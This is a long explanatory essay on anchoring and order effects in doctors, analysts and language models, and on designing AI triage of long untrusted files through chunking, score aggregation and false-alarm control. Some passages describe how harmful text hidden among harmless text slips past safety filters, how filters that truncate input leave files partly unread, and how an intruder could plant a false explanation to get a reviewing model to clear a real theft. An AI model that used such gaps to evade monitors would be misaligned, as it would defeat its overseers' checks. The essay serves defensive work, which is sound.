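| Premature closure | The analyst reads a ticket about a database migration and closes the alert |

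A single wrong verdict can fit several of these descriptions. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, reviewed 16 articles and found 28 named biases. In summarizing one hospital study, they name anchoring as the most prominent bias in one passage (for 2019) and premature closure in another. Martínez and Martínez cite an experiment in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained.

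Martínez and Martínez propose separating anchoring from confirmation bias by independently varying the type of early cue physicians receive and whether they form their own hypotheses before or after it. The cue would be either meaningless ("you are the 47th patient today") or a suggested diagnosis. Researchers would also record which tests the physicians order, because someone with confirmation bias mainly requests tests that could support the favored diagnosis.

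The same distinctions help us interpret the experiments on language models. When Feng and colleagues allowed models to submit a diagnosis at any time, many showed premature closure. The effect that Srirag and colleagues called anchoring was not primacy, because moving the chief complaint did not clearly change the final scores.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a mathematical model that predicts when people favor early or late evidence. In the model, a person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each item of evidence, so the current belief is the anchor for the next adjustment. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model's central assumption as a contrast effect, meaning that the stronger the current belief, the more an opposing item lowers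 it and the less a supporting item raises it.

Let *S* be the current belief and *w* the strength of a new item, from 0 to 1. The new belief is

*S* + *β*(1 − *S*)*w* after a supporting item, and

*S* − *αSw* after an opposing item,

where *α* and *β* are the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence. Suppose an analyst starts at 0.5 on whether someone stole the database, and both sensitivities are 1. One item points toward theft and one against it, each with a strength of 0.5.

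| Order | After one item | After both items |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

In both orders, the final judgment leans toward the later item, which is a recency effect. Under probability theory, the order would not matter. An item that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 divides them by three, so together they return the analyst's estimate to 0.5.

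With sensitivities of 1, the gap between the two orders always equals the product of the two items' strengths (here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), whatever the starting belief. An analyst who started at 3 percent would end at 26 percent in one order and 51 percent in the other, although the correct answer is still 3 percent. The formula describes how people adjust their beliefs, and an operator should not use it to weigh evidence of rare threats.

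If both items point the same way, their order makes no difference. Each supporting item leaves a fixed fraction of the existing doubt, and multiplying those fractions gives the same result in either order.

### When people favor the first or the last item

The example assumes the analyst updates the belief after every item. If people give a judgment only at the end of a short series of simple items, Hogarth and Einhorn predict primacy, because the first item sets the anchor and people adjust for all the others at once. Asch's lists fit this description. When the items are complex, Hogarth and Einhorn again predict recency, because people tend to update as they go even if nobody asks for a judgment until the end.

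The model also allows for primacy in long series, because people become less sensitive to new evidence as they tire or the evidence accumulates. In the worked example, recency disappears if the analyst gives the second item only two-thirds of its normal weight. At half weight, the first item has more influence, and the analyst ends at 0.56 when the evidence for theft comes first and at 0.44 when it comes last.

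*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model's predictions for evaluation tasks. People showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was stronger when the items differed more in value, as the formula implies. Training to help them understand the task did not remove the effect.

Recency may also have causes other than a contrast effect. In an experiment in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people saw a series of colored beads and estimated after each one which of two hidden boxes the beads came from. Their final estimates were higher when the stronger evidence came late in the series. The researchers link this to people giving too little weight at each step to what they already believed. For example, if someone keeps only 80 percent of their earlier belief (measured in log-odds) at every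 step, the first of eight beads has about a fifth of the influence of the last.

Results from human studies also conflict on the direction of order effects, as *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes. The belief-adjustment model can explain many of these results, which makes it harder to test. For example, in a game where people risk bursting a virtual balloon as they inflate it, players may judge each step, judge the whole series or switch between the two, according to *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*. A researcher who picks one of these modes after seeing the results can use the model to explain either primacy or recency.

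### Auditors, air defense officers and intelligence analysts

Researchers have also applied the model to professionals who weigh evidence as it arrives. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) used a 1989 version to study auditors. Experience does not seem to protect professionals reliably from these effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that experienced tax professionals were affected by the order of the evidence but not by the client's preferred answer, while the reverse was true of inexperienced ones. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practicing physicians, scenarios that included an earlier assessment. The participants anchored on it, and their level of training made no significant difference.

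Air defense is closer to security triage, since an officer has to decide whether an aircraft is hostile and whether to act. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested officers on Patriot missile system simulators. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and took different actions when the same information arrived in a different order. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, a later account of this research by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, explains the underlying prediction that the more convinced a person already is, the more the same contrary evidence should change their mind.

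Intelligence agencies have tried to reduce such effects with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists all plausible explanations, compares each item of evidence with every explanation, and looks for evidence that rules explanations out. Martha Whitesmith tested ACH in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias in an Intelligence Analysis Scenario* (2019) and found that it did not reduce the proportion of participants who showed confirmation bias or serial position effects (primacy and recency).

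Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel also tested ACH in 2019, by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. One possible reason for these results is that an analyst filling in the table still reads the evidence in some order and can favor an explanation from the start. Liu and Wang gave their triage models a similar record of competing explanations, but a separate program enforced the procedure, so the models could not skip steps.

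### A triage note that named heart failure

Laboratory experiments cannot show how much an early impression matters in ordinary work. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for anchoring in the records of 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had congestive heart failure and were short of breath. Heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal.

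Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. In 4.1 percent of cases, or about 4,400 visits, this note mentioned heart failure. Other notes might say only "shortness of breath". Ly and colleagues compared visits with and without the mention of heart failure, adjusting for age, several risk factors for a clot, the severity of the heart failure and other differences. They also, in effect, compared visits to the same doctor, so differences in how cautious doctors were could not explain the result.

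| Outcome | Note named heart failure | Note did not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Doctor ordered a BNP test, used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
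| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Doctors tested for clots about a third less often when the note named heart failure. The 30-day figures show no clear difference in clot risk between these patients and the others, so lower risk does not seem to justify the reduced testing. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note may have anchored doctors on heart failure and delayed the diagnosis of some clots.

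The 30-day comparison is important but imprecise. At the low end of the interval, the risk would be about a fifth lower in the group whose notes named heart failure, which could justify part of the difference in testing. The comparison also misses any clot not found within the 30 days. The difference in emergency department diagnoses depends on very few patients, since the unadjusted rate of 0.05 percent in about 4,400 visits is roughly two people.

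The study also did not assign the notes at random. Patients who told the nurse that their heart failure had worsened may have told the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may have responded to the patient rather than the note. The nurse may also have known that a patient had frequent flare-ups, or seen signs that are not in the records. Ly and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and expect anchoring to account for only a small part of delayed diagnoses overall. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier anchoring research had focused on numbers and that controlled experiments would help.

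The study also did not compare two orders of the same facts. Every patient had a diagnosis of heart failure, and the note made that diagnosis more prominent and let the doctor see it earlier. The proposed remedy is to give doctors the patient's general signs and symptoms first, without a diagnosis. A security team could similarly label an alert "large outgoing transfer" instead of "probable backup".

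### Numerical anchors in language models

Language models can reproduce the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave six small, older models questions about the United Nations with a low or high number from a roulette wheel. The study calculated the probability that each model assigned to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers. The higher number usually raised the average, by amounts that varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the rankings because the experiment might have been in the models' training data.

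A price negotiation is a more realistic test. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models play the buyer and seller of 161 products. In one condition they told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in another they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table shows the buyer's average score, which is 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at the highest price the researchers considered acceptable.

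| Model playing both roles | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

The warning recovered between about a sixth and a half of the buyer's loss. However, an opening price, unlike the arbitrary number on the wheel, gives the buyer some information about what the seller might accept. Two parties who meet halfway will also agree on a higher price if one of them starts higher.

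Takenami and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible to anchoring as buyers. Other researchers disagree about whether stronger models anchor less. Huang and colleagues compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, according to Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the models reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

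Memorization may explain part of this disagreement. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without relying on the anchor. In preliminary tests by Jhang, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had memorized so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned confirmatory tests of anchoring for them. A large model may therefore look resistant to anchoring on trivia but still anchor on a question whose answer it can't have memorized, such as whether an alert is real. Memorization is less likely to explain the reasoning models' advantage in negotiations, but that result covers only two models, both now old.

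### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making another one later and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar remedy by asking models for either one estimate or five weighted estimates in a single response. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt said that they came from a random number generator. Jhang measured their effect with an anchoring index:

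index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. A model that answers 120 after the high anchor and 80 after the low one has an index of about 0.5.

Asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.946 to 0.338. Its estimates after the high anchor had been about 2.2 times those after the low anchor, and this fell to 1.3 times. But gpt-oss-120b's index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. These are descriptive averages, and Jhang did not use them to confirm an effect in either direction. Still, based on these results, an operator has little reason to expect that the remedy will help an untested model, or that it is harmless for one that barely anchors.

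The wording of the request for estimates also seems to matter. In a small follow-up with probability problems written as stories, asking GPT-4o mini for five estimates raised its average error from 10.9 to 19.3 percentage points. When it gave a single best estimate first and then five in ascending order, the error was 7.3 points. There were only four problems per condition, so the exact figures are unreliable. The model writes the five estimates one after another, with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent. This is likely a problem with all such prompts.

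### Sequences in people and in models

Experiments that vary the order of evidence allow a more direct comparison with the belief-adjustment model. Igoe and colleagues placed one strong result among nine neutral ones. Four of the seven model configurations gave the strong result more weight when it came first, two gave it more weight when it came later, and one showed no clear difference. The belief-adjustment model with constant sensitivity predicts no order effect here, because neutral items don't change the belief, so the contrast effect can't explain either pattern. Fading sensitivity could produce the primacy effect, but not through fatigue, since language models don't get tired.

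*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measured points. The Gaussian process reached the same final estimate whatever order the points arrived in, but the language model's final estimate depended on the order. The language model's confidence fell and then recovered as points arrived. In one order, it stayed confident for longer while learning little from the new points.

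In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), models repeatedly chose how much stock to order before demand was revealed. Early profit margins continued to influence their orders after the margins had changed. The study attributes this to attention mechanisms that give early cues too much weight. But the persistence is not evidence about attention, because a model with its earlier decisions in its input might just continue the pattern.

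### Similar behavior with different causes

Even in people, the cause of anchoring is uncertain. The traditional explanation is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, so people with less time should end up closer to it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier could not confirm this prediction in four studies with 898 participants in total. In two of those studies, which departed from the classical procedure, the anchoring effect itself disappeared.

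Order effects in language models may have causes that don't apply to people. The U-shape can arise partly from the structure of a transformer, and there is no reason to think this structure explains primacy in a nurse. Models may also copy biases that people have described in writing. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research that reported strong or weak loss aversion in people. The models' choices showed more loss aversion when the summaries reported a strong effect, even though the texts described loss aversion as a bias.

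The prompt in that experiment told the models to answer using only the text provided, which may explain some of the copying. The experiment did not test anchoring, but it shows how a model could reproduce a human bias without the mental process behind it. Valencia-Clavijo also warns that anchoring-like behavior does not imply that models share the human mechanism. The claim that a model "anchors" is therefore best read as a description of its answers.

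### What helps people and what helps models

The remedies for people also depend on the cause. For anchoring, Martínez and Martínez recommend delaying the final decision or considering several diagnoses at the start. For confirmation bias, they recommend looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The results of Rebholz and colleagues cast some doubt on delays, since extra time did not reduce anchoring on numbers. An anchor can also improve doctors' estimates when it is the true frequency of a disease, which people otherwise tend to neglect.

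Some causes of human error have no direct equivalent in a model. Awanzo and Thompson list time pressure, a lack of unbiased feedback, and social influences such as the fear of blame. They report proposals for better feedback, training and a more supportive workplace, but this doesn't show that such changes work. A model has no career to protect, so the operator has to state in the instructions the consequences of a wrong dismissal.

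A bigger practical difference is that people remember a case they have already judged. A doctor who has read "heart failure" in the triage note can't erase it from memory, and asking the same doctor to judge the case again in a different order would mostly test whether they remember their first answer. An operator can restart a language model without its earlier verdict and give it the same records in another order. With more than a handful of records, the operator can try only a sample of the possible orders, since ten records have more than 3.6 million. Restarting removes the influence of the earlier answer, but any tendency the model learned in training to favor certain positions in the input remains.

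People have an advantage when a case needs a second opinion, because they differ so much from one another. In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012) asked 168 emergency physicians how they would manage 30 written trauma cases. Guidelines required prompt transfer of the seriously injured patients. The median physician failed to do this for 80 percent of them, but the middle half of the group ranged from 40 to 97 percent. With that much variation, a second physician had a fair chance of catching what the first one missed.

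Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies may not help much either. The six models that Srirag and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the correct triage levels, so even a unanimous vote could have been wrong.

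## How to divide long untrusted input into chunks

An operator can divide a long file into short chunks and have one model read them all, instead of having several models read the whole file. Short chunks reduce the losses from dilution, length and position, and unlike truncation, chunking leaves nothing out. But the model gets many more chances to raise a false alarm, and it never reads two distant records together.

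### Chunk length, stride and coverage

The procedure has two settings, the chunk length *w* and the stride *s*, both in tokens. The first chunk covers tokens 1 to *w*, and each later chunk starts *s* tokens after the one before. If a chunk would run past the end of the file, the software moves it back to end at the last token. The model scores each chunk in a separate request that contains the same instructions and none of the other chunks. The software then combines the scores into a verdict on the file.

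If the stride *s* is shorter than the chunk length *w*, neighboring chunks overlap, and any passage of up to *w* − *s* + 1 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. The last chunk that starts at or before the passage's first token starts at most *s* − 1 tokens before it, since otherwise the next chunk would also start at or before that token. This leaves at least *w* − *s* + 1 tokens of the chunk for the passage. The final chunk runs to the end of the file, so any passage that starts inside it fits too.

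If chunks are *w* tokens long and start *s* tokens apart, a file of *n* tokens that is longer than one chunk needs (*n* − *w*)/*s* chunks, rounded up, plus one. For the 40,000-token case file with *w* = 1,024 and *s* = 512, (*n* − *w*)/*s* is about 76.1, so the file needs 78 chunks. Any passage of up to 513 tokens lies whole in at least one chunk. This includes the 150-token passage about the copied database, which lies whole in two chunks in about 71 percent of possible positions.

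The next table compares other strides for the same file and chunk length. The last column assumes that the model wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, that these errors are independent, and that one flag is enough to escalate the file.

| Stride | Chunks | Longest passage certain to be whole in a chunk | Tokens read | Harmless files escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (no overlap) | 40 | 1 token | 40,960 | 33% |
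| 768 | 52 | 257 tokens | 53,248 | 41% |
| 512 | 78 | 513 tokens | 79,872 | 54% |
| 256 | 154 | 769 tokens | 157,696 | 79% |

Without overlap, a cut would split the 150-token passage at about 15 percent of its possible positions. A stride of half the chunk length keeps the passage whole in at least one chunk but doubles the number of tokens the model reads. The operator also pays for the instructions 78 times, although many providers can store and reuse them.

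The software should measure chunk length with the tokenizer of the model that will read the chunks. In *ChunkRank*, Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) split 500 long documents with a limit of 6,000 tokens per chunk. Two common programs that estimated tokens from the number of characters exceeded the limit in about 0.6 percent of chunks, and the largest chunk had 7,397 tokens. A character limit that is safe for English would allow about 20,000 tokens of Japanese. If the model's server then truncates the excess, part of the file goes unread even though the pipeline has recorded every chunk as read.

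### How false alarms add up

If the model flags a share *f* of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, a harmless file of *n* chunks produces at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 78 chunks, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per chunk becomes about 54 percent per file, and 0.1 percent becomes about 7.5 percent. To keep the rate for the whole file at 1 percent, the operator needs a rate per chunk of

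1 − 0.99^(1/78) ≈ 0.013 percent,

or one false alarm in about 7,800 harmless chunks. A threshold strict enough to achieve this will usually also miss more real evidence.

Dividing 1 percent by 78 gives almost the same figure and remains safe when the errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one chunk raises a false alarm can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. *TextSeal* (2026) searches documents for watermarks, statistical marks showing that a language model wrote a text, and uses this bound to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however long the document is.

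Errors in a real file are likely to be correlated, because neighboring chunks share half their tokens and all the chunks come from the same few authors. *ByteMark* (2026), another paper on watermarks, describes the two extremes. If several tests always raise false alarms together, running all of them produces no more false alarms than running one. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate grows by the full amount. Suppose that 5 percent of harmless files belong to people who write about break-ins for a living, and that the model flags 20 percent of the chunks in those files and none in the others. The average false-alarm rate per chunk is still 1 percent, but only about 5 percent of harmless files produce a false alarm, instead of the 54 percent expected if errors were independent. However, those false alarms would repeatedly fall on the same few employees.

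An operator shouldn't assume that correlation will help this much. When *ByteMark* measured false alarms across six related searches of the same text, the rate was close to what independent errors would produce. Correlation also makes overlap less useful. If the model misses the lines about the database in one chunk, it may well miss them in the next for the same reason.

It is safer to measure false alarms on whole files. The operator can run the complete procedure on several thousand files known to be harmless, record each file's highest chunk score, and choose a threshold that only 1 percent of them exceed. This accounts for the correlation. Because longer files have more chunks, their highest scores tend to be higher, so the operator should set separate thresholds for different file lengths.

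### Ways of combining the scores

The simplest rule is to escalate a file when its highest chunk score passes a threshold, but each way of combining scores loses a different kind of evidence.

| Rule | Works best for | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | One clear passage | Weak signs repeated throughout the file |
| Average score | Weak signs repeated throughout the file | One clear passage in a long file |
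| Number of chunks above a threshold | Evidence that recurs | Evidence that appears once |
| Second reading of flagged chunks with their surroundings | Passages that look harmful only in isolation | Anything the first reading missed, and real evidence that the surroundings seem to explain |

Suppose the chunk about the copied database scores 0.95 and the other 77 each score 0.02. The highest score is 0.95, but the average is only 0.032. Suppose instead that a user harasses someone through hundreds of mildly hostile messages, which raises every chunk's score from 0.02 to 0.05. The highest score is still very low, but the average is two and a half times what it would be without the harassment.

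*SpecGuard* (2026), which concerns hidden triggers in streams of requests to a model, explains why averaging helps in the second case. Random variation in the average of *W* scores shrinks by a factor of the square root of *W*, while a shift that affects every score keeps its full size. With 78 chunks, averaging makes such a shift stand out almost nine times as clearly, provided the scores vary roughly independently. If only one score shifts, averaging divides the shift by 78 and makes it almost nine times harder to see. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a compromise that averages every run of a fixed number of consecutive scores and takes the highest average. This suits evidence that is concentrated in one part of the file but too weak to stand out in any single chunk.

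Requiring more than one flag before escalating a file reduces false alarms. If each chunk has an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, the share of harmless files escalated falls from 54 percent with one required flag to 18 percent with two and 4 percent with three. But the theft appears in only one place, so it may produce just one flag and be missed. Overlap also distorts the count, because a harmless sentence shared by two chunks can cause both to be flagged. The software should therefore count flags on neighboring chunks as one.

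A second reading is usually a better way to reduce false alarms when a single passage can be decisive. For example, the surrounding records may show that a suspicious database copy is only a scheduled job. If the first reading flags 1 percent of harmless chunks and the second confirms 5 percent of those flags, about 4 percent of harmless files still reach an analyst. The second reading adds little work, because a harmless file has on average less than one flagged chunk. However, it also increases misses. If each reading recognizes 90 percent of the real evidence it receives, the two together recognize only 81 percent. The surrounding records are also untrusted, so an intruder could write a false explanation that persuades the second reader to clear a real theft.

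### HaloGuard and the evidence for chunked reading

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report Astroware AI released in July, describes two small open models that classify requests as safe or unsafe before they reach a larger model. It proposes splitting long input into chunks that overlap by half, such as 1,024-token chunks that start every 512 tokens, and flagging the whole input if any chunk is classified as unsafe. Because this requires running the model several times, the company recommends it mainly for checks that run in the background, where no user is waiting for an answer.

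The smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones, averaged over seven English benchmarks. These figures are for single prompts, so they don't measure the chunking procedure. If the model wrongly flagged harmless chunks at the same rate and its errors were independent, it would flag about 97 percent of harmless case files split into 78 chunks.

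Longer chunks would mean fewer chances for error. The report's own example divides a 10,000-token input into four chunks of 4,096 tokens, for which the same calculation gives 16 percent. But the training examples were no longer than 1,200 tokens, so the error rates could be quite different on chunks more than three times that length.

The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on language. In a multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 68.5 percent of harmless prompts in Indic languages. At that rate, even a harmless file of two chunks would have about a 90 percent chance of a false alarm. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests using the larger model to review cases the smaller one is unsure about. But the larger model still flagged 60.7 percent of the Indic prompts, so its review would not solve this problem.

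*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that chunking reduces misses. The researchers placed each of 94 hateful texts among three harmless news passages and asked language models to translate the combined text. A safety filter first screened the input, either whole or in chunks of up to 300 words. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 still produced a harmful translation.

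| Filter | Hateful text alone | Mixed input, read whole | Mixed input, read in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Reading in chunks recovered most of the detection that three of the filters had lost when about a thousand words of harmless text were added; the fourth had lost little. The test favored chunking because each hateful text was roughly the size of a chunk and so made up most of at least one. More importantly, every input contained hateful text, so the comparison couldn't measure false alarms. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested filters for hidden instructions in long documents and found that shorter chunks led to fewer misses but many more false alarms. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's single-sentence readings had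 the same problem with false alarms in an extreme form.

Chunking may not help a capable model that knows what to look for. Nautiyal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 factual questions about documents of more than 8,000 tokens, supplied either whole or in chunks of up to 6,000 tokens. On one set of 100 questions, it answered 36 percent correctly with chunks and 35 percent with the whole document. On another set, it answered 59 percent correctly with chunks and 57 percent with the whole document. However, the questions named their subject, which a triage prompt often cannot do.

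In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 often returned answers for irrelevant chunks. On the first set of questions, it returned an answer for 64 percent of the chunks, even though the documents averaged 3.5 chunks and each answer lay in a single passage. A triage prompt should therefore explicitly allow the model to answer that a chunk contains nothing relevant, and the operator should check how often it does so.

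### Where to cut

Fixed cuts are predictable and guarantee coverage, but they can separate a command from its timestamp or the body of an e-mail from its sender. Cutting at natural boundaries avoids much of this. *Smooth Reading* (2025) describes a simple method that splits text into paragraphs and merges them up to a size limit. It splits paragraphs that are too long into sentences and, if necessary, splits those at commas and other smaller breaks.

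Seemingly natural boundaries, such as page breaks, may be poor places to cut. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) examined a 45-page German document and found that page-by-page cuts separated closely connected text on more than half of the pages. Chunks of several pages separated less of this text.

Cutting at natural boundaries alone also doesn't guarantee that every passage will appear whole in at least one chunk, because a passage can continue from one paragraph into the next. In untrusted text, the text's author also chooses the line breaks and punctuation, which influences where the cuts fall. It is safer to cut between records that the operator's own software created, such as log entries or messages, and to repeat enough whole records in the next chunk to preserve the overlap. If a record is too long for one chunk, the software can divide it with fixed cuts and repeat its sender,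 source and time at the top of each piece, counting those added lines toward the chunk's length.

### Meaning spread across chunks

No way of combining chunk scores can recover a connection that was missed in every chunk. For example, if the login from a new country and the large file copy are in different chunks, every score may be low. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents chunking as a defense against harm spread over a long input, but a rule that flags an input only when at least one chunk is judged unsafe cannot detect harm if each chunk looks safe.

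Nautiyal and colleagues measured this kind of loss with questions that required facts from different places. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 55.1 percent correctly when it read each document whole and 34.6 percent when it read chunks. The documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, and the researchers deliberately cut them into 256-token chunks, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about longer chunks. But chunks of any length can separate facts needed to answer the same question.

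Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three sources of loss: missed connections between chunks, mistakes within chunks, and mistakes in combining the results. They express each loss as the share of the ideal score that remains, then multiply the shares. If the shares are 80, 90 and 95 percent, the system keeps about 68 percent of the ideal score, and using a better model to read the chunks cannot recover the connections lost between them.

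They also proved that chunking eventually beats a single reading if the single reader's loss, measured as a logarithm, grows more than proportionally with input length while the loss per chunk stays bounded. In their tests, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, performance on some tasks fell rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens. Newer models may not show this decline until the input is much longer. The proof doesn't imply that chunking works well on very long input, since a constant logarithmic loss per chunk still makes the score shrink exponentially as the number of chunks grows.

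A triage system therefore needs a whole-file reading as well. It can connect distant records but may miss a short passage that the chunk readings are more likely to find. The system should escalate a file if either method flags it. If each method has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5 percent per file, the combined rate is at most 1 percent.

If the file exceeds the context window, the second method can work from notes on each chunk, though this carries the risks of any hierarchy of summaries. What the notes should contain depends on the final question. In an example from Xu, Zhu and colleagues, the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. Each reader has to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the second-smallest alone is not enough. Similarly, notes on a security file should list every login and large transfer with its time, account and address, even those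 that look routine in their own chunk.

### Input too long to read in full

Some files will exceed any budget for time or money, and common tools handle them badly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared 14 filters that look for hidden instructions, running each as its documentation describes. Ten truncated long input at limits between 512 and 2,048 tokens. A filter with a 512-token limit would read 1.3 percent of the case file but return a score for the whole file. The other four read the input in chunks, scored each chunk, and used the highest score.

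Much larger limits can have the same effect. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the language models used as classifiers received up to 2.4 million characters of a conversation, or 640,000 for one of them. The software removed earlier turns from longer conversations and, if a model still rejected the input, retried with half the limit. This is practical in an experiment, but in a live system the retry could discard half of the evidence and return a score with no indication that anything was removed.

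The pipeline should keep its own record of which tokens the model has read. A chunk whose request failed, timed out or returned an unreadable answer counts as unread. If any part of the file is unread, the system may escalate the file but must not dismiss it, because finding nothing in one part is weak evidence about the rest. A partly read file with no flags should get a separate verdict of "incomplete" and a list of the unread parts.

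If an incomplete file can safely wait, the system can finish reading it later or with a cheaper model. If it can't, as with a patient in an emergency department, the case should go to a person immediately. Anyone who can submit very long input could, deliberately or not, cause enough of these referrals to overwhelm the staff. An operator that controls how input arrives can set a length limit and tell the sender when a text exceeds it. A security team can't do that with its own logs, so it has to budget for reading them or accept that some cases will remain open.

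## How to order the input, combine repeated readings and test the result

Chunking determines which text the model reads in each request. The pipeline must also arrange that text relative to the instructions. If the model reads a file more than once, the pipeline must combine the verdicts into one.

### Where to put the instructions

Model providers disagree about where to put the question and instructions relative to the documents. For inputs of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting the documents first and the question, instructions and examples after them. An older version of the guide reported a benefit of up to 30 percent from putting the question at the end, but the current one gives no figure. Google also recommends putting the question last for Gemini 3, and warns that the model may drop prohibitions that come too early in a complex prompt.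 But OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a 2025 model, recommends putting instructions both before and after the documents, or before them if the instructions appear only once.

Putting the triage rules before the case costs less. A provider can reuse text it has already processed only from the start of a prompt up to the first point where it differs from an earlier prompt, so an operator pays full price every time for rules placed after the case. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* therefore advises developers to put reusable instructions in a message at the start. It also announces that, from GPT-6.2 onward, one of the company's interfaces adds the contents of its "instructions" field after the input. An operator who switched to GPT-6.2 without changing any code may therefore have moved the triage rules from before the case to after it.

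Experiments don't settle the matter either. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five small open models classified single sentences by topic or sentiment. Accuracy was 6 to 47 points lower when the sentence came between the instruction and the request for an answer than when the instruction and request were kept together. Two models scored below 50 percent on a task with only two labels, so they may sometimes have given no valid label. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by at most about 6 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) likewise found only minor effects on contest mathematics.

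With longer text, whether it is better to put the question or instructions before or after the text depends on the model and on where the evidence is. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of finding passages in transcripts, GPT-5 mini found 63.3 percent of those in the last third when the question came first and 48.3 percent when it came last. When Li and colleagues moved the instructions around inside long United Nations reports, accuracy improved in the parts near the instructions and fell in those farther away.

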